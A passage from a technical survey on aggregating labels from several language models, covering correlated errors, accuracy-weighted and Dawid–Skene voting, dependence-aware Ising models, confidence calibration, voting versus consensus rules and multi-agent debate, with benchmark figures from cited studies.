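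The models do share errors, but 15 random guessers would also reach about 98.4%, so that ceiling isn't evidence of collective knowledge. On 22 of the questions that at least one model got right, at most three of the 15 models were correct, fewer than the nearly four expected from guessing alone. Treating those 22 as luck lowers the ceiling to 91.1%, barely above Gemini's score. This correction is rough, because a strong model can get a question right without guessing even when the others can't.

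Differences in strength also hurt this vote. The models scored from 57.7% to 90.5%, with a mean of 74.6%, and each had one vote. The panel beat its average member by almost 10 points but scored below each of its four strongest. A vote among those four might have done better.

Reading the items that every model gets wrong can also reveal problems with the labels. Only five of the Colombian questions were missed by every model. One required a document that the prompt didn't include, one was ambiguous, and one depended on a disputed legal doctrine. In the other two, the correct option was "both" or "none", which models tend to avoid. In a moderation project, such items might point to a gap in the guidelines or a mistaken gold label, problems that a better model wouldn't fix.

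### When related models outvote the best one

Several models from one developer can have more influence on a vote than their accuracy justifies. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) studied 17 models that answer questions about images. The models came from eight families, with five from the Qwen2.5-VL family alone. On VQAv2, a general set of these questions, the error correlation averaged 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. Because the answers are short free text, wrong votes can spread across many different answers, and five votes for the same mistake may be enough to win.

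| Question set | Best member (%) | Majority vote (%) | Oracle (%) | Best member right but outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (general) | 86.29 | 86.25 | 95.06 | 2.5% of questions |
| TextVQA (reading text in images) | 82.88 | 85.67 | 94.18 | 1.5% |
| GQA (relations between objects) | 64.25 | 63.72 | 83.39 | 6.5% |

Bugaud attributes the outvoting to ties between models of the same family, and tested a remedy where each family first agrees on one answer and then the families vote. This recovered between 18% and 26% of the outvoted questions, but it also made some right answers wrong because weak families gained influence. Overall, it did worse than an ordinary accuracy-weighted vote on two of the three sets. Since the remedy left most of the outvoted questions uncorrected, much of the outvoting probably comes from errors that models in different families share.

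A smaller pool can be about as accurate as a larger one. Keeping only the best model of each family cut the panel from 17 models to eight. Accuracy under the weighted vote stayed at 64.02% on GQA and fell by only 0.07 points on VQAv2, but by 0.74 points on TextVQA.

The vote beat the best member by 2.8 points on TextVQA, where errors were less correlated than on the other two sets and several models were nearly as accurate as the best. Bugaud also trained a classifier to choose among the candidate answers by how many models and families supported each one and how accurate those models were. It reached 66.47% on held-out GQA questions, 2.2 points above the best member. Unlike Chen's routers, it used the models' answers as well as their past accuracy, which gave it more evidence about which model was right but required every model to answer every question.

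### When a weaker model helps

Adding a weaker model to a stronger one creates chances to correct it and chances to spoil it. Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, calls these rescue and damage. Let r be the share of items that the stronger model gets wrong and the weaker one gets right, and d the share for which the reverse holds. The items that both get right cancel out when one accuracy is subtracted from the other, so

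accuracy gap = d − r

Suppose B is right on 5 of the 15 comments that A gets wrong. A leads B by 5 points, so A must be right on 10 comments that B gets wrong. A rule that combines the two helps only if it accepts B's corrections at more than twice the rate it accepts B's mistakes. The rule needs a way to tell corrections from mistakes, such as asking each model several times and giving more weight to the one that answers consistently.

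The accuracy gap between two models also limits how much a perfect selector could gain over the better one. If both models are right 80% of the time, the selector can gain at most 20 points. If one is right 90% of the time and the other 70%, their average accuracy is the same, but the selector can gain at most 10 points.

Ali tested these ideas on pairs drawn from ten open models. The plain correlation between two models' results barely predicted the gain from combining them, partly because the highest possible correlation depends on the models' accuracies. The correlation divided by that maximum accounted for 67% of the variation in gains on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. A formula that also used the accuracies, with its coefficients fixed on SuperGPQA, ranked pairs well on digital-forensics tasks (rank correlation 0.84) and moderately well on GPQA Diamond (0.51).

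A classification test at Walmart shows how much the strengths and errors of a panel's members matter. In *Unified Multi-Task Relevance Modeling for E-Commerce*, Rokon, Acharya and colleagues (2026) trained three models to label pairs, such as a search query and a product, as irrelevant, partially relevant or relevant. They tested two versions of the panel on 453,511 pairs. The first version named the task in the input text, and the second gave each task its own final layers.

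| Version | Gemma 2 2B (%) | Llama 3 8B (%) | ModernBERT (%) | Vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task named in the text | 87.14 | 87.88 | 89.26 | 88.04 |
| Separate layers per task | 88.04 | 88.27 | 88.31 | 89.96 |

In the first version, the two weaker models pulled the vote 1.2 points below ModernBERT. In the second, the three models were almost equally accurate, and the vote beat the best of them by 1.65 points and the best single model from either version by 0.70 points. Rokon and colleagues attribute the improvement to the smaller accuracy gap and more varied errors. The smaller gap can't be the whole reason, because the vote went from slightly below its members' mean accuracy to 1.75 points above it. A change that large means the members' errors overlapped less.

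Panels put together without such care usually score lower than their best member. Kim scored every three-model vote from pools of 20 to 30 models. The vote beat the panel's best member in 404 of 4,060 panels on MMLU-Pro, 72 of 1,540 on TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions), and only 7 of 1,140 on questions that require facts from several documents. In every panel, though, another member correctly answered at least one item that the best member missed. Chen scored all 455 three-model panels from the core pool. On average, they scored 10 points below their best member on MMLU-Pro and 2 points below on the mixed set.

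These averages include many panels that no one would choose, such as one strong model with two poor ones. A search for the best panel better shows what selection can achieve. On medical questions, *From Small to Large* (2026) reports 88.0% for a vote of 12 models and 88.3% for the best single model. The best of all possible panels had four members and reached 89.4%. That panel was chosen using the test answers, so on these questions, choosing members for a plain vote could have gained at most 1.1 points over the best single model.

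### Selecting for difference

Choosing the models that differ most is a poor strategy if the measure of difference mainly picks out weak models. Kim examined one such measure, the share of items that at least one of two models gets wrong. Across panels, its rank correlation with the members' average error rate was between 0.97 and 0.99, so maximizing it would be almost the same as choosing the least accurate models.

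Turkmen and colleagues look instead for models that add information about the correct label. They prove that if errors are independent, the best panel of a given size consists of the most accurate models. When errors are correlated, their method starts with the most informative model, then repeatedly adds the one whose answer would most reduce uncertainty about the label, given the answers already collected. A lookup table built from labeled items turns each pattern of answers into a final label.

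They tested the method on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, which they converted to true-or-false items. In a typical run it chose GPT-5-chat, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Picking by accuracy alone put four OpenAI models first. A method that penalized similar answers gave too much weight to difference and chose a Llama model with 66.0% accuracy as its second member.

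In a typical run, the information-based panel of five models had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models and about 16.9% for GPT-5-chat alone. Only the information-based panel improved on a single call, by about 0.6 percentage points. On MMLU, the best panel had six members and an error rate of 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for the six most accurate models and about 15.0% for GPT-4.1 alone. Labeling film reviews as positive or negative was the closest of the three tests to everyday classification. The models were 91% to 96% accurate on it and made very similar errors, and the gains were modest.

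The lookup table also limits the size of the panel. Thirteen models can produce 8,192 patterns of true-or-false answers, but the MMLU test had only 8,000 items from which to learn what each pattern meant. With all 13 models, the error rate rose to about 17.1%.

A team without labeled items can still measure how differently models write. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a file-compression program to compare the responses of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. Two responses share structure if they take up much less space when compressed together than separately. Tieman and Markou corrected for length and for which characters the responses contained.

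They then compared the 200 most varied five-model panels with other panels whose members were equally accurate. A panel gave an answer only if at least three of its models agreed on it. Over ten benchmarks, the varied panels gave 72.4 right and 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, while the matched panels gave 71.6 right and 12.7 wrong. Questions that all five models got wrong were also slightly rarer in the varied panels, by 0.39 per 100. This is good evidence that difference helps when accuracy is held equal. But they compared the varied panels only with other panels, so the result doesn't show whether the varied panels would beat their best members.

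### A mixture or more samples of the strongest model

A team can use the same number of calls to sample its best model repeatedly instead of adding other models. The samples share most of their errors, so the gain is usually small, but weaker models can't outvote the best one. Chen notes earlier work in which repeated sampling often beat a mixture of models, and mixing helped only when the models were of similar quality.

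Chen tested that condition with six models that scored between 74% and 86.5% on MMLU-Pro. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 between samples of the best model. With three answers each, the mixture beat repeated samples of the best model by 2.7 points on average, with leads from 1.0 to 5.0 points across 60 ways of dividing up the samples. On MATH-500, where the models' errors were more alike, the lead was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance. The evidence supports mixing similar models, but it comes from only one group of models and doesn't establish how similar they must be.

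Adding weaker models can sometimes give higher accuracy than using the best model alone. *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026) tests a system that combines answers proposed by several models. In one test, taking every proposal from the best model gave an accuracy of 0.380, and using all seven models equally gave 0.344. A combination chosen by a step-by-step search reached 0.498, with most of its proposals coming from models other than the best one. In another test, the search raised accuracy only from 0.786 to 0.812.

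A moderation team can start by measuring each candidate's accuracy on labeled comments. If one model is well ahead, as Gemini was on Colombian law, it is safer to use extra calls for more samples from that model. If several are close, the team can take the best from each family and count how often they correct one another. It should then score the panel, the best member and the repeated samples on comments it did not use to make the choice.

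## Weights, confidence and consensus rules

A plain majority vote gives every agent equal weight, even though agents are rarely equally accurate. Suppose three agents choose between two labels and make independent errors. If their accuracies are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the majority is right 79.2% of the time, compared with 90% for the best agent alone. If their accuracies are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, the majority is right 82.6% of the time, compared with 80% for the best agent. The first panel should therefore use its best agent's answer, while the second should use the majority vote.

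### Weighting votes by accuracy

Bayes' rule gives the right weights. Assume that the two labels are equally common and that agent i is right with probability p_i whichever label is true. A vote for "offensive" from this agent is then p_i / (1 − p_i) times as likely on an offensive comment as on a harmless one. A vote for "not offensive" has the inverse ratio. If the agents' errors are independent, their ratios multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Each agent therefore adds a fixed weight to the label it chose:

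w_i = log(p_i / (1 − p_i))

The label with the larger total weight wins. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) traces this rule to Nitzan and Paroush, who showed in 1982 that it is optimal when the accuracies are known and the errors are independent.

In the first panel, the weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The two weaker agents have a combined weight of 0.81, so they can never outvote the strong one, and the panel is right 90% of the time. When both weaker agents vote against the strong agent, the strong agent is right four times in five. In the second panel, the weights are 1.39, 0.85 and 0.85. The two weaker agents have a combined weight of 1.69 and win whenever they agree, so the weighted vote gives the same result as a plain majority vote.

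Two equally accurate agents can overrule one with an accuracy of 0.9 only if each has an accuracy above 0.75. If each agent's accuracy is only 0.6, it takes six in agreement to overrule that one. An agent that is only as accurate as a coin flip gets no weight, and one that is less accurate gets a negative weight, so its vote counts toward the other label. If all agents are equally accurate, their weights are equal, and *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that a plain majority is then the best rule.

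When one label is rarer, the sum also includes its log-odds. If 10% of comments are offensive, the total for "offensive" starts at log(0.1/0.9), or −2.20. An "offensive" vote from an agent with an accuracy of 0.9 adds 2.20 and brings the total to zero, so that vote alone is right only half the time.

These weights depend on accuracies that a team has to estimate. If an agent labels 45 of 50 test comments correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 79% to 96%, so its weight could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1. An agent that gets all 50 right would have an infinite weight and decide the label of every comment, so the estimate has to pull extreme scores toward the middle. A small labeled sample can still be useful. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) reports that using the labels to calibrate a full panel of judges usually works better than using them to drop the least accurate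 judges.

### Dawid–Skene: estimating reliability without gold labels

In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each annotator's reliability from the votes alone. When the annotators are LLM agents, it describes each agent by a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of each answer for each true label. This is more informative than a single accuracy score. For example, one agent might catch 95% of offensive comments but also flag 30% of harmless ones, so its "not offensive" votes are stronger evidence than its "offensive" votes.

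The method alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the matrices:

1. Start with the vote shares. A comment with two "offensive" votes out of three counts as two thirds offensive.
2. Treat these shares as the true labels and count how often each agent gives each answer on each kind of comment. The counts give the confusion matrices and the frequency of each label.
3. Recalculate the label probabilities for every comment. For each possible label, multiply its frequency by the matrix entries for the votes that the agents cast, then rescale the results so that they add up to one.
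4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probabilities settle, and choose the most probable label for each comment.

This works because accurate agents agree with others more often than inaccurate ones do. In the first panel above, the strong agent agrees with each weak agent on 58% of comments, and the weak agents agree with each other on 52%. For two independent agents with accuracies p and q, and an agreement rate a,

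(2p − 1)(2q − 1) = 2a − 1

The three agreement rates give three equations. If most agents do better than chance, the only solution is the true accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6.

A team with some gold labels can measure the confusion matrices directly. *CrowdAgent* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does this in a system that combines language models, small trained classifiers and people. The system uses Bayes' rule to turn their answers into a label and a confidence score, and sends items with confidence below a threshold (0.99 by default) for another round of labeling. On posts about disasters, accuracy rose from 76.9% after the first round to 89.4% after eleven. The three rounds of human labeling contributed 8.5 of the 12.5 points, so most of the improvement came from people rather than from better pooling of the models.

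### What goes wrong when agents share errors

Dawid–Skene assumes the agents' errors are independent given the true label. Suppose the two weak agents in the first panel are near-copies that agree on 90% of comments. Each is still right 60% of the time, and their agreement with the strong agent is still 58%. The same equations now estimate the copies' accuracy at about 95% and the strong agent's at about 59%. When the copies agree, the method assigns more than 99% confidence to their label, but that label is right only 61% of the time.

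Knowing each model's accuracy doesn't solve this problem. In the invented moderation panel, the log-odds weights of models A, B and C are 1.73, 1.39 and 0.94, so B and C together outweigh A. The weighted vote therefore gives the same labels as the plain majority and is still less accurate than A alone. If the models' errors were independent, B and C would usually be right when they both disagreed with A, but in this panel A was right in 7 of 11 such cases.

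Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, model the correlations between judges' votes. An Ising model has a term for each judge's tendency to vote "toxic" and a term for each pair's tendency to do so together. If the pair terms are the same for toxic and harmless comments, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but with weights that account for the correlations. If they differ, which judges agree with each other is also evidence about the label.

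They prove that ignoring this evidence can cause misclassification even with an unlimited number of judges that are each better than chance. In their example, votes on harmless comments lean only modestly toward "not toxic". On toxic comments, nearly all the judges vote the same way, usually correctly but sometimes not. A lopsided vote for "not toxic" therefore indicates a toxic comment, but a rule that assumes independence treats it as strong evidence that the comment is harmless. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens, and real judges may rarely behave this way.

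They also tested six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on three two-label tasks. They fitted every method that needed fitting to the judges' votes, without gold labels. The weighted vote in the table assumes that the judges are independent.

| Task | Plain majority | Weighted vote | Ising, same pair terms | Ising, separate pair terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
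| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Is a summary factually correct? | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

Modeling the dependence between judges improved the weighted vote by 7 to 8 points, a large gain. But the table has no single-judge baseline, so it doesn't show whether the panel beat its best member. The fuller model also needs a lot of data. With six judges, it has 15 pair terms for each label, and fitting them for the toxicity result used 3,000 comments.

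Other results are less encouraging. Weighting produced small gains in Kohli's nine-judge tests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested two rules for deciding which majority labels to trust. One discounts agreement among judges whose errors are correlated, and the other counts only the judges who support the label and are outside a group with a known weakness. When they altered the gold labels so that this group was wrong more often, the second rule made the retained labels 2.3 to 4.9 points more accurate than a simple vote threshold did. The first rule didn't help, and at the highest level of alteration it lost 3.3 points. On eight sets of human-labeled factuality questions, neither rule beat a plain majority.

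These rules select labels to keep and never change them, so the results don't contradict the Ising experiment. They do show that a single correlation figure can mislead. As Hossain and colleagues altered more labels, the panel's majority became less reliable even though the judges looked more independent, with the correlation between their votes falling from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number of votes rising from 3.4 to 6.0.

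Some newer methods try to tell whether judges agree because they are right or because they share a bias. *JABER* (2026) describes CARE, which separates the quality of an item from factors that influence several judges at once. JABER itself tracks both the probability that a label is correct and the probability that the judges share a bias, and updates them as new judgments arrive.

### Confidence on individual items

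An agent with 85% accuracy may be nearly certain about one comment and close to guessing on another. A confidence-weighted vote replaces the agent's overall accuracy with its confidence c in each answer, so the weight becomes log(c / (1 − c)). The confidence can come from the agent's own rating, the probabilities of the words it generates, or how often it repeats the same answer across samples.

The weights are right only if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Suppose an agent reports 95% confidence but is right on only 70% of such answers. Its vote gets a weight of 2.94 when it should get 0.85. It can outvote two well-calibrated agents that are each 80% confident, whose combined weight is 2.77.

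Calibration corrects this by fitting a curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy on labeled items. It can't add information that the stated confidence lacks. If an agent reports the same confidence for every answer, calibration gives all of its answers the same weight, and the method reduces to weighting the agent by its overall accuracy.

ReConcile, a debate method from 2023, also uses confidence during the discussion. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes ReConcile's agents as refining their answers over several rounds with confidence weighting until they reach a consensus. Calibration therefore matters more, because an overconfident agent can influence the others' revisions as well as the final count.

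### Combining confidence across agents

Calibrating each agent in a debate doesn't give a calibrated confidence score for the system's final label. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio studied this problem with pairs of open models in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026). Each agent answers alone, reads the other's reasoning and answers again. Their main method, gated fusion, keeps an agent's revised answer only if its confidence has risen by more than a threshold learned from labeled items. It then combines the two remaining answers.

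If the agents agree, their log-odds add. Two agents with confidences of 0.8 and 0.7 give

0.8 × 0.7 / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.90

If the two agents disagree, the more confident agent's label wins, and subtracting the smaller log-odds from the larger gives a confidence of 0.63. Both formulas assume that the agents' evidence is independent, but the agents may have read the same arguments. Elahi and colleagues therefore multiply the combined log-odds by a discount fitted on labeled items. The discount was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. At the median discount, two agreeing agents have a combined confidence of 0.81, hardly more than the first agent's alone.

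The discount changes the reported confidence but not the chosen label. In the hate-speech test on the HatEval dataset, it roughly halved the average gap between self-reported confidence and accuracy, from 0.088 to 0.043. That would help a moderation team decide which posts to send to a person.

The next table shows the change in the labels' weighted F1 compared with the better of the two agents working alone. Separate labeled items were used to choose that agent. Weighted F1 averages the labels' F1 scores in proportion to how common each label is. The weighted vote uses all four answers, two from each agent. Here, the weighted vote and gated fusion both use self-reported confidence.

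| Task (change in points) | Debate on every item | Debate only after disagreement | Weighted vote of four answers | Gated fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (HatEval) | −3.25 | +4.81 | +1.99 | +3.40 |
| Stance (VAST) | −6.02 | −2.21 | +0.42 | −0.57 |
| Stance (EZStance) | −8.20 | −0.64 | −0.94 | −0.92 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | −4.82 | −0.16 | +1.28 | +0.50 |
| College exam questions (MMLU) | +4.37 | +3.14 | +3.81 | +3.44 |

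Gated fusion avoided the large losses from unrestricted debate, but on hate speech it gained less than limiting debate to posts on which the agents disagreed. When confidence came from word probabilities, its gain on hate speech fell to 1.59 points. The hate-speech agents were weak on their own, with F1 scores between 0.50 and 0.68, so the gains may be smaller for stronger models. The single agent also made fewer model calls than the combined system, which used answers from both agents before and after the debate.

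Much of the improvement in confidence did not require debate. Elahi and colleagues progressively discarded the least confident answers and measured the accuracy of the rest. When they combined only the agents' independent answers, the median score was within half a point of the full method's.

### Voting or required consensus

A panel can also keep talking until enough agents accept one answer. Tillmann defines consensus as no agent disagreeing or, ideally, every agent explicitly agreeing. He also infers that no optimal decision process exists from Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of combining preferences can meet a certain set of fairness conditions. This inference doesn't hold for classification, because the aim is to find the correct label rather than to treat preferences fairly, and the log-odds rule does that optimally when its assumptions hold.

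Kaesberg and colleagues compared seven decision rules in discussions among three agents with different expert personas, all running on the same Llama 3 model. Four were voting rules, which the agents used after three rounds of discussion:

- In simple voting, each agent picks one answer.
- In ranked voting, each agent puts the answers in order.
- In cumulative voting, each agent divides up to 25 points among the answers.
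- In approval voting, each agent accepts as many answers as it likes.

The other three were consensus rules, which ended the discussion once more than 50%, more than 66% or all of the agents agreed. With three agents, the first two are effectively the same rule, because two out of three is just over 66%. On MMLU, these two rules ended discussions after almost exactly the same number of rounds.

The table gives average scores for each type of rule, leaving out approval voting. The baseline is one agent that reasons before answering. Scores are accuracy in percent, except for SQuAD 2.0, which uses F1.

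| Task | One agent, 8B | Voting, 8B | Consensus, 8B | One agent, 70B | Voting, 70B | Consensus, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 | 75.5 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 | 60.8 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| GPQA | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 | 68.0 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 78.2 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
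| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 | 66.8 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

With the 8-billion-parameter model, consensus beat voting by an average of 2.8 points on the three knowledge tests, and voting beat consensus by 13.2 points on the three reasoning tests. Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that repeated checks catch factual errors, while voting leaves room for different lines of reasoning. But the reasoning result depends heavily on MuSR, where voting led by 26.4 points and the small model often failed to follow the prompt, both alone and under the consensus rules. The 70-billion-parameter model followed the prompt, and consensus led on MuSR by 1.3 points. With this larger model, voting's average lead on the reasoning tests fell to 4.4 points, and consensus's lead on the knowledge tests fell to 0.7 points.

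The only large remaining difference was on SQuAD 2.0, where voting led by about 13 points with both models. In that test, agents extract an answer from a passage or recognize that it contains none. With the smaller model, voting did better when the passage contained an answer and consensus did better when it didn't. On StrategyQA, which is closer to classification because it has only two labels, the two types of rule differed by 0.2 and 1.0 points, about as much as repeated runs of the same rule. With the larger model, the single agent beat both the voting and consensus averages on four of the six tests.

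The comparison doesn't fully isolate the decision rule. Voting took an average of 3.38 rounds and consensus 1.42, so the amount of discussion also differed. Llama's tendency to agree affected the results too. Under majority consensus, 80% of MMLU discussions ended in the first round. Under approval voting, agents often accepted every answer, and 59% of discussions reached no decision within five rounds.

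The agents normally spoke in turn, so later ones saw an earlier answer before giving their own. When Kaesberg and colleagues had every agent draft an answer alone first, scores rose by up to 3.3 points.

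## What happens when models read one another's answers and revise

When agents revise their labels in a debate, they correct some mistakes and introduce others, so debate helps only if the corrections outnumber the new mistakes. In most comparisons, a plain vote on the agents' first answers has done about as well as the debate that followed.

### One round of debate

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, write out the standard form of debate as a procedure:

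1. Each agent reads the item and answers alone, giving a reason and a label.
2. Each agent then receives the item again, along with its own latest response and the latest responses of the agents it can see.
3. The prompt tells the agent to use these opinions as advice and give a final answer. All agents answer at once, so none sees a revision from the same round.
4. Steps 2 and 3 make up one round, and they repeat for T rounds.
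5. The most common label in the last round becomes the panel's label.

Debate among N agents takes N × (T + 1) calls if each agent answers once and then revises T times. In the fully connected version, every agent sees every other agent's response. In a sparse version, each agent sees only a few neighbors' responses. In a centralized version, one agent reads all the responses and writes the updated answer.

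### Corrections and new mistakes

Let a be the agents' average accuracy before a round. The correction rate c is the share of wrong labels that the round turns right, and the harm rate h is the share of right labels that it turns wrong. Afterwards,

new accuracy = a + (1 − a)c − ah

Accuracy therefore rises only if c/h is greater than a/(1 − a). Suppose agents correct 25% of their wrong labels and change 10% of their right ones to wrong. If they start at 50% accuracy, they gain 12.5 points and lose 5, ending at 57.5%. If they start at 80%, they gain 5 points and lose 8, ending at 77%. At these rates, revision improves accuracy only if they start below 71.4%. More accurate agents have fewer wrong labels to fix and more right ones to lose, so at 90% accuracy the correction rate has to be more than nine times the harm rate for revision to help.

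This formula tracks individual agents, so the panel's vote must be counted separately. Suppose two of three agents are right on each of two comments. After a round, the third agent corrects its label on the first comment, but one of the right agents switches to the wrong label on the second. The agents still have four right labels out of six, but the vote, which was right on both comments, is now right on only one.

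### Debate compared with a vote on the first answers

Choi and colleagues separated the effect of voting from that of revision by scoring the vote before any agent had read another's answer. Each panel had five copies of one small model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1-8B. The table shows fully connected debate after two rounds of revision, which takes 15 calls, compared with five for the vote. The single-agent figures are averages over five runs.

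| Task (accuracy, %) | Qwen, single | Qwen, vote | Qwen, debate | Llama, single | Llama, vote | Llama, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 99.0 | 76.0 | 73.2 | 89.0 | 82.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.1 | 94.0 | 88.7 | 73.9 | 87.3 | 79.3 |
| Medicine (MMLU) | 78.7 | 79.4 | 80.5 | 74.4 | 82.0 | 78.7 |
| Formal logic (MMLU) | 49.1 | 54.0 | 55.6 | 37.9 | 51.6 | 52.4 |
| Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 62.7 | 69.3 | 67.7 |
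| CommonsenseQA | 81.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 67.7 | 78.0 | 72.7 |
| Better of two responses (HH-RLHF) | 47.7 | 48.7 | 49.7 | 44.4 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| Average | 72.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 |

On average, the vote beat debate by about three points with each model, but much of that lead came from the two mathematics tasks. On the other five tasks, where agents choose from fixed options, debate was about one point ahead with Qwen and about one point behind with Llama. Each of these sets has only 126 to 300 questions, so the two methods effectively tied. On HH-RLHF, every method scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

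Extra rounds didn't help. Qwen's average fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five. Choi and colleagues also ran three GPT-4 agents on four of the tasks, and one round of debate changed the vote's accuracy by at most one point.

The way a program extracts the final answer can determine whether debate or voting scores higher. Under the extraction rules from earlier debate work, debate beat voting on GSM8K by 75.3% to 67.0%. When agents were told to put the final answer in a fixed format, voting won by 94.0% to 88.7%. Part of the gain in earlier studies may therefore have come from debate making answers easier for a program to read.

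### The martingale argument

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a simple model of belief. Each agent keeps a count for every label and picks a label with a probability equal to its share of the total. Suppose the counts are 6 for the correct label and 4 for the wrong one, so each of five agents is right with probability 0.60. A round of debate then has three steps:

1. Each agent picks a label. On average, three of the five pick the correct one.
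2. Every agent sees all five labels, including its own, and adds one to the matching count for each.
3. On average, the counts become 6 + 3 = 9 and 4 + 2 = 6. The correct label's share is 9/15, which is still 0.60.

Any particular round can go either way. If all five agents pick the correct label, its share rises to 11/15, or 0.73. If only one does, it falls to 7/15, or 0.47. These movements cancel out on average. For a belief p, a total count A and N answers,

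expected new belief = (pA + Np) / (A + N) = p

A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value. In this model, debate neither improves nor worsens the average agent.

Revision can change the vote's accuracy even when the average agent's accuracy stays the same. In the example, the vote of five agents is right 68.3% of the time before revision and 67.5% after one round, because the agents' beliefs have all shifted together and their errors are now correlated.

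The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition. The model also assumes that a message only adds to a count, so a reason that points out a misread word has no more effect than a bare label. The model therefore leaves out much of what could make debate useful, such as agents that have different facts or annotators that apply a codebook to one another's reasons.

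Choi and colleagues checked the prediction by tracking the agents' mean accuracy over five rounds. It stayed nearly flat on most tasks, but Qwen's fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. Accuracy also seems to level off only after the first exchange. In the first round listed, Qwen's agents averaged 54.0% on arithmetic, compared with 81.4% for an agent working alone. The theoretical model doesn't predict a loss that large. It fits better on the multiple-choice tasks, where accuracy changed little in the first exchange.

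If agents could recognize right answers, debate would work much better. In one test, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to lock in every correct answer as soon as an agent gave it. After five rounds, Qwen scored 68.3% on formal logic, compared with 50.0% in ordinary debate. They then tried two rules that use the previous round's majority instead of the answer key. Under one, an agent kept any answer that matched the majority, and under the other, it switched to the majority answer 30% of the time. After two rounds, both rules raised Qwen's average to 76.3%, still slightly below the plain vote.

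### Confidence and more varied first answers

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed how debate starts and how agents revise their answers. They sampled ten initial answers instead of five and kept the set of five with the most distinct answers. Each agent also reported its confidence from 0 to 10, after training that rewarded correct answers and accurate confidence.

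They prove that if confident answers are more often right, the expected belief in the correct label rises. In the example above, suppose three agents are right and two are wrong, and each right answer adds 1.2 to its label's count while each wrong one adds 0.7. The correct label's share becomes 9.6/15, or 0.64, instead of 0.60. The proof assumes the link between confidence and correctness, so training has to produce it.

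With both changes, debate beat a five-answer majority vote in all 16 comparisons (two models on eight test sets), by about 2.4 points on average. Debate also led on two datasets that Zhu and colleagues had not used in training. But the vote apparently used the untrained model, and it had half as many first answers as debate and no further rounds. Comparing debate with a confidence-weighted vote among the trained agents would show how much of the gain requires debate.

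Varied first answers without training beat the vote in 11 of the 16 comparisons but lost by more than two points on the full MMLU with both models. Selecting for variety can add mistakes as well as right answers. If nine of ten samples are right, a random five will include the wrong one half the time, but the most varied five always will. With two labels, the method can only make sure that both appear, and they already do when the panel disagrees.

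### Passing on only some of the messages

*Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) kept the agents but changed what they read. Before each round, another model call selects the responses that differ most from one another and from the current majority. The agents receive those responses unchanged, along with an uncertainty score for each one and the result of the last vote. The table shows average accuracy over six test sets with four agents.

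| Model | Majority vote (%) | Ordinary debate (%) | Filtered debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.9 | 52.9 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.4 | 54.3 | 64.0 |
| Falcon3-7B | 73.3 | 72.2 | 74.4 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 68.5 | 68.9 | 71.1 |

Filtered debate scored higher than the vote with every model, but Nguyen and colleagues report the better of two rounds for each debate method, which favors debate because the vote has only one result. On the four multiple-choice sets, the average lead was 2.1 points, and nearly three quarters of it came from formal logic.

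Disagreement may not be the main reason the filter helps. On arithmetic with Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary debate scored 46.3% and adding the filter raised this to 79.7%, but a filter that kept similar answers instead still reached 73.0%. The filter also removed fewer messages than its description suggests. On the two tasks where Nguyen and colleagues counted them, it kept an average of 2.7 to 3.8 of the four messages.

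The content of the messages also affects performance. Chun and Ahmed (2026), in *What Do Agents Communicate?*, removed one kind of content at a time from the messages in five multi-agent designs. Performance dropped significantly when they removed either the reasoning or the checks of earlier work. But in the designs where agents read all the answers and revise, such checks appeared in fewer than 10% of responses, which leaves the agents with little protection against bad arguments.

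### Right answers that agents abandon

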